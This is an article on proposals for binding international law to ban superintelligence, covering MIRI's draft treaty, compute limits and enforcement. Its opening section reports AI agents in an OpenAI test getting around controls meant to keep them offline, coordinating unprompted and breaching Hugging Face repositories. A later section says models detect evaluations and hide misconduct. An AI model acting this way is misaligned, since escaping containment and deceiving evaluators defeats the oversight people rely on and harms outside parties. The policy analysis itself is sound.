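# Calls for binding international law on superintelligence, and how it would be enforced

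## The alarm of 2026 and the demands it produced

Calls for binding international law on superintelligence are demands that states agree on rules for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and be legally bound to follow them. A small circle of researchers and campaigners had warned about such AI for years without much effect. In the second half of 2026, legislators and some governments took up the subject. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken out of a test and into another company's systems, and researchers at a leading developer had said publicly that the technology they work on could cause human extinction. The proposals that followed range from a ban to promises by AI companies.

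### Terms

Superintelligence (or artificial superintelligence, ASI) means AI that substantially exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word with a 2014 book, according to the science magazine Nautilus. Superintelligence remains hypothetical, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that there is no agreed technical threshold for its arrival. A law against it therefore has to name something that inspectors can recognise during development.

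Much of the fear concerns recursive self-improvement, a route to superintelligence in which an AI system helps design and train a more capable successor, which then does the same. AI systems already write code and run experiments for their developers, though none has yet produced a successor without people. Alignment also comes up often in the warnings. It is the effort to make an AI system do what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are.

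American official texts now use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence of any kind. On 22 September 2026 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reported. A week later he signed an executive order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the meaning of "artificial intelligence" in US statute, so it covers even an ordinary chatbot. Statutes and earlier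 regulations and contracts keep the old wording. The order also gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a new definition to be written into law, so the meaning may change again.

In November VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made using "SI". That understanding, which appeared in no written statement from the talks, concerns the AI that armies use today. A reader who took "SI" to mean superintelligence, as researchers do, would wrongly think that the two governments had begun to deal with it.

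A pledge is a promise that its maker can drop without breaking any law, while a binding rule creates a legal duty. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September is a pledge. Trump called it "morally binding", but law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, cited in Nautilus, pointed out that it sets no consequences for breaches. States make pledges too. In 2015 a UN expert group set out 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly endorsed them, as a defence and technology adviser recalls in The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. The norms are still voluntary, and attacks on critical infrastructure continue.

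A binding rule also needs verification and enforcement, or nobody can apply it. Verification is checking that another party is keeping the rules, and enforcement is what happens to a company, person or state that breaks them. The same adviser wants four duties to be mandatory: independent tests before release for models above a certain amount of training computation, reports of serious incidents to an international registry, advance notice of large training runs, and proof that a developer can suspend a dangerous system. These duties would let outsiders see more, but they don't establish what would happen to a company that trained a model in secret, or to a state that protected it. A US bill to ban superintelligence instead emphasizes penalties, which deter only people who expect to be caught. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the bill would force offending corporations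 to shut down and send individual developers to prison for 20 years.

### From the Hugging Face attack to Wang's essay

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their safeguards reduced for the purpose. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They turned an internal software system into a message board, coordinated there without human direction, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for AI models and data, where they copied four private code repositories. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives this account, based on the technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August. The company stressed that no customer data was affected and that the test conditions differed from those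 of its products. Although the attack did not involve superintelligence, it gave later warnings a concrete case of agents harming an outside party without being told to, and of a developer not stopping them in time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported further hacking incidents in the weeks that followed.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He announced his departure in seven posts on X, and TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces the central passages. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, accusing both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence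 and gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Common Dreams reported that the posts received 153 million views in their first 36 hours. Other counts are consistent with that figure but don't confirm the 36-hour period. Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) gave more than 150 million on 11 September, and the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) gave 169 million on 13 September. By paddo's count, Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI over similar concerns had reached about 6 million. Paddo attributed the difference to the replies, in which senior people still working at the companies said that Coxon was right.

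In his best-known sentence, Coxon reports that other people believe extinction "could" happen. This is a warning of risk, and it would not be proved wrong if the decade ended without a catastrophe. He also predicted that AI systems will "soon" be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power, but he set no date. He gave dates in interviews, again with a "could". He told The Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits 'We Do Not Yet Have A Plan'*, and he told CNN that the danger could rise sharply as soon as 2027 or 2028. He did not attach a probability to any of these statements.

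Coxon's complaint against Anthropic was also narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Axios, in an interview that Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* summarises, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried about where the pressure of the race would lead. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also takes the posts to mean that the safety work is genuine but too weak for the pressure on it, and that private companies should not take such a decision alone. Coxon wrote that the remedy "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which falls well short of a permanent prohibition.

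Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. In a follow-up he called the risk from present models low; his concern was superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement. Coxon's time limit was the end of this decade, whereas Hubinger's "next decade", in its ordinary sense, runs to about 2036. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) merged the two, saying that the researchers feared destruction "this decade".

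Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors), also wrote in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within "the next few years", though he gave no probability. He added that more senior employees are more concerned. According to Marks, developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against others who are less responsible. He said that current methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that the industry tentatively plans to build AI that will align its own successors better than people can.

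These estimates are good evidence that some well-placed people are afraid, but weak evidence of how large the danger is. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate with no published calculation behind it. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). The newspaper attaches the same condition to Hubinger's estimate, but his post does not include it. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* doubts that anyone has a framework for assigning such probabilities. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but he found the account of thinking inside the two companies disconcerting and plausible.

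On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a bolder prediction in an essay on X. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, and AI would likely outperform the best humans by far in nearly every field. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) sets out his reasoning. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Wang considers those problems more intellectually demanding than most people's daily work. Models still lacked specialist knowledge, context and practical execution, but two years of progress on these gaps made them strong at coding, cybersecurity and work as agents. Then, in November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof, made with Claude's help, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Wang argued that AI research is far less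 demanding than that problem, so he expects models to automate it and improve themselves.

The proof's validity was unsettled when he wrote. Raj reported that scrutiny continued, and Outlook India still called the hypothesis unsolved. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* was more confident, reporting that the proof had passed several important computer checks and that independent mathematicians considered it almost certainly valid. Even a valid proof is weaker evidence about fields where progress depends on slow experiments than about mathematics, where a computer can check the steps. Wang lists experimentation among the remaining gaps. Outlook India also cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that current systems still make basic errors in projects with many steps.

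Wang also warned that he found it hard to imagine people controlling unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or a superintelligence that TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him describing as "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He wrote that society should refuse a "handover" to AI and that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path", but he did not say whether Meta is on that path. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) prints a post from the next day, in which he added that "this path is not inevitable" and named Meta's delay of its Muse model and its part in the White House accord as examples of leadership. Both examples are choices by companies, not laws. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, reposted the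 essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

### The dispute over motives

Many critics did not believe the alarm. VandeHei and Allen report the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products in order to raise their valuations, and invite regulation that would benefit them as the dominant companies. The timing encouraged suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that, by some reports, could reach $2 trillion. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

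The charge about valuations fits Coxon poorly. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. He may have had more help with publicity than he admitted. He told Fox News that he had "not at all" worked with third parties, but the news site Pirate Wires, citing two unnamed people and an email, reported that a communications firm with AI-safety clients had worked on his media appearances. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* relays the Pirate Wires report and notes that it does not challenge his claims about the risk.

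The adviser in The Indian Express concedes that large companies may want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, but replies that the case for regulation does not depend on what chief executives want. He argues that a technology with this much reach should not be left to a few firms' internal policies and the competition between them. This argument is sound but incomplete. The Hugging Face attack supports it, because that case had a victim outside the company and does not require anyone to trust a researcher's sincerity. But motives still matter when insiders describe their colleagues' private fears, because outsiders cannot check those accounts. An expensive testing requirement would also burden a small developer more than a large one, whoever had asked for it. The adviser's proposal eases that problem by testing only models above a computing threshold, though how much it helps would depend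 on where the threshold was set.

### What people asked for

Some of the demands were older than Coxon's posts. Common Dreams dates the bill to ban superintelligence, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, to 3 September; paddo, ten days later, described Sanders as still drafting, but agreed that he had started before the resignation. The demands fall into three kinds, and each has a national and an international form:

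- A ban on developing superintelligence, which the Sanders and Casar bill would write into US law and a treaty would extend to other countries.
- Regulation or pacing, under which development continues with compulsory tests and outside evaluators, or at a deliberately slower rate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for versions of this. On 21 September 20 countries and the European Union called for common safety standards and for work towards a possible new international institution. The United States and China did not sign.
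- Voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord, in which companies promise safeguards and accept no legal duty to provide them.

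## The case for banning superintelligence by treaty

People who want a treaty against superintelligence argue in four steps:

1. Nobody knows how to keep control of a system far more capable than people.
2. Such a system would endanger everyone, wherever its developers built it.
3. A company or country that stops alone falls behind those that carry on.
4. Therefore only a rule that covers every country can work.

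Critics mostly attack the claim about control. Some people who accept that claim still doubt that a universal ban follows from it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, began collecting signatures for the best-known demand for a ban, its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures in late 2025. An undated count on the Statement's own page gives 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

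The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. Such different people could sign partly because the text commits them to so little. It doesn't mention a treaty, an inspector, a penalty or the use of force, and it leaves open who would decide that scientists agree or that the public has consented.

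Signatories also read the statement differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's launch release, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Andrea Miotti, founder and head of the campaign group ControlAI, cites the statement as evidence of momentum behind an international ban. The wording allows both readings, so the signatures show support for stopping until superintelligence is safe, but not for any particular treaty.

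The institute published a US poll alongside the Statement. In it, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to count everyone outside the 5% as opposed to the race, including people with no opinion.

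### Whether anyone could control it

In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a June 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, former defence secretary Lord Browne compares superintelligence with the first nuclear test. Some of the scientists involved feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. He argues that AI scientists, by contrast, now report having no technical means in sight of controlling AI more intelligent than people. He adds that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down.

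The difficulty begins with how developers make these systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, explains in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that people write a relatively small program, which then adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the result talks like a person. Nobody decides what those numbers will do. Miotti's TIME essay *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as admitting that developers "understand 3% of how" their systems work.

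Engineers often use trial and error to make up for what they don't understand, but Yudkowsky thinks this won't work for superintelligence. Methods that control weaker systems could stop working on a stronger one, and the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it. He also doesn't trust tests to give a warning in time, because the latest models can usually detect when they are being tested and may hide misconduct from the evaluator.

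The most direct rebuttal is Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti by a critic with decades of experience in computing. The critic denies that intelligence is a measurable quantity, that AI could improve itself without limit, and that it would form goals of its own. Passing the bar exam, for instance, doesn't make a model fit to practise law. The critic also argues that software has translated instructions into other programs since the early days of computing, and that almost every real process eventually stops improving.

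The first two objections weaken the case only slightly. Campaigners' argument requires only that systems beat people at particular activities, such as hacking and research, not that intelligence fits on a single scale. It doesn't require endless improvement either, because a process that levels off far above human ability would be dangerous enough. The objection about goals is stronger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no wish to harm humanity. Their behaviour supports the narrower claim that a system can harm outsiders while pursuing an assigned task, and harm of that kind falls far short of extinction.

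Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence makes it hard to dispute that nobody knows how to control it today. Supporters of a ban disagree about whether researchers could find a method in time. The Statement allows that they could, since its first condition would otherwise be pointless. Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic, because he expects the decisive lessons to come only from systems that are already too dangerous to build.

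### Why location would not matter

MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty opens by claiming that if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Yudkowsky argues that this global danger calls for a treaty. He would leave products that endanger only their informed customers to the market, and products that harm bystanders, such as cigarettes, to local law, but he thinks products that kill people on the other side of the planet require treaties. Even if only Iceland allowed the necessary data centres, he argues, people everywhere else would still be in danger. He made the same point to the drafters of a proposed national ban on new data centres, who later added a bar on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

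This step depends on the claim about control. If a government could control a superintelligence, other countries would still have reason to fear it, but that government would have a reason to build one first. Browne writes that no state has an interest in anyone developing such a technology. Lord Hunt, another British peer who wants an international moratorium, is more cautious. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he concedes that the major military powers have "a clear incentive" to use superintelligence for a decisive advantage, but argues that in an arms race they could lose control of their own military systems. That should persuade a government that already doubts it can control the technology, but a more confident one would probably keep developing it.

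Many supporters also think extinction is less likely than MIRI does. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, and he still signed the Statement. A risk of that size can justify a ban, since nobody could undo the loss, but anyone who makes this argument has to weigh the benefits a ban would sacrifice. A critic writing in Persuasion lists several, including a universal vaccine and protection against asteroids, and argues that a ban might prevent the invention of tools people need to survive other disasters.

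### Why stopping alone would not be enough

On 14 November 2026, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to ask Trump and Xi for a treaty banning superintelligence. The two presidents were to meet at a summit in Shenzhen the following week. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that the organisers, Stop The AI Race, held rallies in about 20 cities that day. Zack Davis, a former software engineer quoted in enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, explained the protesters' reasoning that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does.

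People at AI companies say similar things. Hunt recalls that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that developers carry on partly because they believe their rivals are less responsible. The companies take this as a reason to stay in front, but campaigners conclude that governments must stop everyone together.

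Yudkowsky argues that one person or company couldn't stop AI research by quitting. If Hassabis tried to close DeepMind, he writes, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy its chips, because Nvidia already sells all it can make. He also argues that a partial success wouldn't save a proportionate number of lives. Closing one coal plant slightly reduces warming, but stopping 5% of AI research would only briefly delay the same outcome.

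He rejects private violence largely for the same reason. The essay followed a Molotov cocktail attack on the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and some opponents of regulation had argued that anyone who truly feared extinction would have to approve of such attacks. Yudkowsky replies that desperation doesn't make a useless act useful. AI development would continue without Altman, and violence would lose the movement the public sympathy it needs to get a law passed. He compares the present with 1945, when people who feared nuclear war worked for international controls instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines.

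His second reason concerns the purpose of law. State force, at its best, comes from a few known sources under rules people can learn, so they can avoid it by obeying. People have no such protection from a private attacker. Some readers who replied to the essay disputed his claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often, noting that victorious movements tend to hide or excuse their violence. His practical case would hold even if those readers were right, because it depends mainly on how easily the AI industry replaces people and companies.

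A company that stops alone gets overtaken, because it can't prevent its rivals from buying chips. But a country that controls part of the chip supply can slow other countries as well as itself, so a few governments could achieve a good deal before the rest agreed.

### From a few countries to all of them

Miotti's plan relies on that kind of leverage. In June 2026 he argued in the magazine Persuasion that "We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence". He wrote two more articles on the subject in September. In an essay for TIME, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", the term OpenAI had used for the Hugging Face attack. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, written for the British broadcaster LBC, he proposes that countries prohibit superintelligence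 at home, make bilateral agreements with others and use the West's hold over AI chips to check compliance. He calls for "a coalition of strong countries" that also makes sure nobody else builds superintelligence, rather than "a global regulator".

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but outsiders would obey a coalition because of its power over chips or its threats. The ban could therefore cover every country without every government's signature, which makes the plan easier to start. But if China refused to join, a Western coalition would be trying to impose a ban on the country most able to resist it.

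ControlAI has begun with national law. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit superintelligence in the United Kingdom, restrict its precursors and start British efforts towards an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's (2026) *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law. In the United States, the Sanders and Casar bill would also make it official policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office.

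Some people share the campaigners' fears but want a different remedy. A July 2026 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommends a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries move slowly and openly towards superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that outsiders would see everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Miotti objects that slowing down "would do nothing" about extinction. His objection goes too far, because researchers could use the extra time to look for the method of control that the Statement requires. It holds only if researchers would fail however long they had, or if companies would go ahead without such a method.

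Other strategists would rely on deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (who now leads AI at Meta), combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competition, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary. Under the paper's idea of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This needs no treaty, but it works only if rivals notice the project in time.

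Another objection is that a worldwide ban would require a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky replies that governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without making ordinary people obey inspectors in daily life. A ban on superintelligence would likewise affect the few who could spend billions on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre. The comparison is a good answer to the worry about tyranny, but it is less reassuring about whether a ban would succeed. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and the world has survived that partial failure. If one superintelligence anywhere would be fatal, a ban would have to stop every attempt to build one.

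Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, sees another danger in the Statement's condition for lifting the ban. He asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without building it first. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he thinks the ban would lead to an official institution where governments built the technology themselves, and so held it alongside their armies and police. MIRI's allies reply that their treaty would forbid governments from building superintelligence too, an argument made in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This addresses the fear of a government monopoly while the ban lasts, but leaves open what evidence could justify lifting it.

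### What the texts leave open on enforcement

| Text | Inspecting body | Penalty | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | None | None | Not mentioned |
| Browne's commentary (RUSI) | None | None | Not mentioned |
| LBC article (Miotti) | None; rejects a global regulator and relies on control of chips | None | "Credible deterrence", with no details |
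| *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky) | "International supervision" of data centres, with no body named | State force under national law, with no sentence specified | Conventional strike on an illegal data centre if diplomacy fails |

Miotti's "credible deterrence" could mean anything from trade sanctions to an attack. The vagueness may help him recruit politicians who would never agree on a specific measure, but deterrence works only if the other side knows what it risks. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for a "trust but verify" regime, which also doesn't specify the consequences of a violation.

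Yudkowsky proposes keeping all the expensive chips that train and run large AI models in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats warn it that conventional weapons would destroy the site unless it shut down. He thinks nuclear retaliation is unlikely and would accept the risk. He argues that governments should announce all this in advance because wars often begin when one side misreads a warning. On one view, Hitler mistook the polite wording of British messages about Poland in 1939 for a sign that Britain would give way.

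His candour has made the proposal easier to attack, as when opponents distorted his 2023 remark about airstrikes. It also makes clear that anyone who believes a single superintelligence would be fatal has to prefer a military confrontation with a nuclear state to one unmonitored data centre. Most of the Statement's signatories have never said whether they share that preference.

### Whether a law can define superintelligence

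Campaigners' texts define superintelligence differently. The Future of Life Institute describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while its launch release uses "most cognitive tasks", a much lower bar. Miotti writes of swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that "no human can control". A company could escape a law worded that way by claiming that it could control its system. A practical problem with all three descriptions is that an inspector could confirm that a system fit them only after it existed.

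One answer is to regulate something measurable that comes before superintelligence. The MIRI draft would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Inspectors can estimate that number without defining intelligence. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full version of the draft, that new development methods could make the agreement less effective. If developers learned to get the same ability from less computation, they could train a dangerous system without exceeding the limit.

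A low limit guards against that but also restricts more AI that is harmless. Yudkowsky wants the line "drawn sharply and conservatively", because nobody knows how close the danger is. The draft's limit is well below the computation used to train today's leading models, so developers could not legally train their successors in the same way. This is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that a ban would not affect other AI development for science, defence and the economy.

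Other proposals regulate risk without defining superintelligence. In a debate with Ball, Tegmark argued that safety standards need not mention superintelligence, according to the summary in *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*. A company would have to show that its system could not escape human control or teach terrorists to make biological weapons, much as a drug maker has to show that a medicine is safe. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would let government AI safety institutes set the threshold, and suggests a maximum risk of losing control of 0.002% a year, which it gives as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the known failure rates of its parts, but no comparable method exists for AI. A regulator enforcing this limit would therefore have to reject every advanced system or rely on a guess.

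Supporters also reply that negotiators can begin without a finished definition of superintelligence. Nuclear powers limited their weapons through a series of treaties, starting with a partial test ban in 1963, and worked out many of the details during negotiations. This precedent is a fair reason to start talks before the definition is settled. It is less useful for writing the definition, because a nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, whereas the danger of an AI system may depend on abilities its developers haven't yet discovered.

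## What a drafted ban treaty contains

The most complete draft of a ban treaty is a 15-article agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, released in November 2025 and published in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. They call its numbers best guesses and leave much to annexes that negotiators would have to write, including the exact definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring chip factories.

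The draft describes superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could establish that in advance, so the draft creates a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build it. Officials would have to prove only how much computation a developer used, not what the developer intended or what the model could do.

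### Who would decide

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, which could admit others later. The Council could act only if both countries agreed. It would appoint a Director-General to run the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, review training runs and decide which research to restrict. In an emergency the Director-General could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

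Scher and colleagues give the two countries this much power because they lead in AI and because a small council can react quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that a pact between only the two countries might hold for a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join. They expect most to do so, partly because members could buy and keep AI chips under supervision, while suppliers would normally have to refuse sales to non-members.

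The consensus rule weakens the agreement against its two most powerful members. The Council has to approve each challenge inspection, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. To make up for this, the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, which would also run their own intelligence efforts. The United States might know that China was cheating and still be unable to get a ruling. It would then have to act alone, as the draft's article on protective measures allows.

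Smaller members could only make recommendations, while two powers could amend the agreement through the Council without their consent. The French or Indian government, for example, would be asking its parliament to accept obligations that those two powers could later change. A country that disliked an amendment could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

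Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island, so the drafters suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it. Taiwan already does this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

### What developers could still train

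Companies could go on running the models they already have. The limits apply to training, and they depend on the amount of computation:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, then written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body changes the limit or grants an exemption |

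Training several well-known models took more compute than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its successor DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ by the company's own figure. The draft would have allowed it only with approval, since it used about 30 times the lower threshold. Models trained with around 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless.

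The draft treaty sets a separate limit for older models because many developers have published their model weights. Nobody can recall those copies, but governments could try to stop people from improving them with large amounts of further training.

A developer seeking approval for a training run between the two thresholds would have to report its training code, data and estimated computation. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site, and either side could refuse approval. The inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could later ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

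A hospital group in Brazil that wanted to use 5 × 10²² FLOP to train a model on medical scans would need signatures from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The technical body could waive much of this process, because the draft allows exemptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, subject to a veto by either government. Without such exemptions, a dispute between the United States and China could delay harmless projects in countries that had no part in it.

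The drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit the computation used to train it because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Their precedent for setting a limit below the existing level is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. That precedent shows that states have accepted such cuts before, but it is less useful for choosing the limit, because better algorithms can make a given amount of computation more dangerous in a way that has no equivalent for ship tonnage.

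### The 16-chip calculation

The draft requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be kept in a facility that inspectors monitor, because a training limit would have little effect if anyone could assemble a large computer in private. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

A simple calculation shows why the drafters chose 16. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, and a training run might use half of that capacity:

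- 16 chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.
- 10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks.
- 10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 125 million seconds, or about four years.

The owner of an unmonitored cluster could reach the lower threshold in two weeks but would need years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues estimate half those times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Their figures are safer to rely on, because a developer in a hurry would probably choose the faster method, and the draft counts the extra operations towards its limits.

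The rule makes a forbidden run slow but not impossible. Someone could also try to split the work across ten buildings with 16 chips in each. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would then take about ten weeks at the faster rate, if the groups could work together without losing speed. The draft closes this loophole on paper by treating chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. It also caps a cluster's memory and restricts research into training across scattered sites.

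### Finding the chips that already exist

Some rival plans would monitor only newly made chips, on the theory that these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reject this because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the world's supply, and could still use old chips that stay hidden.

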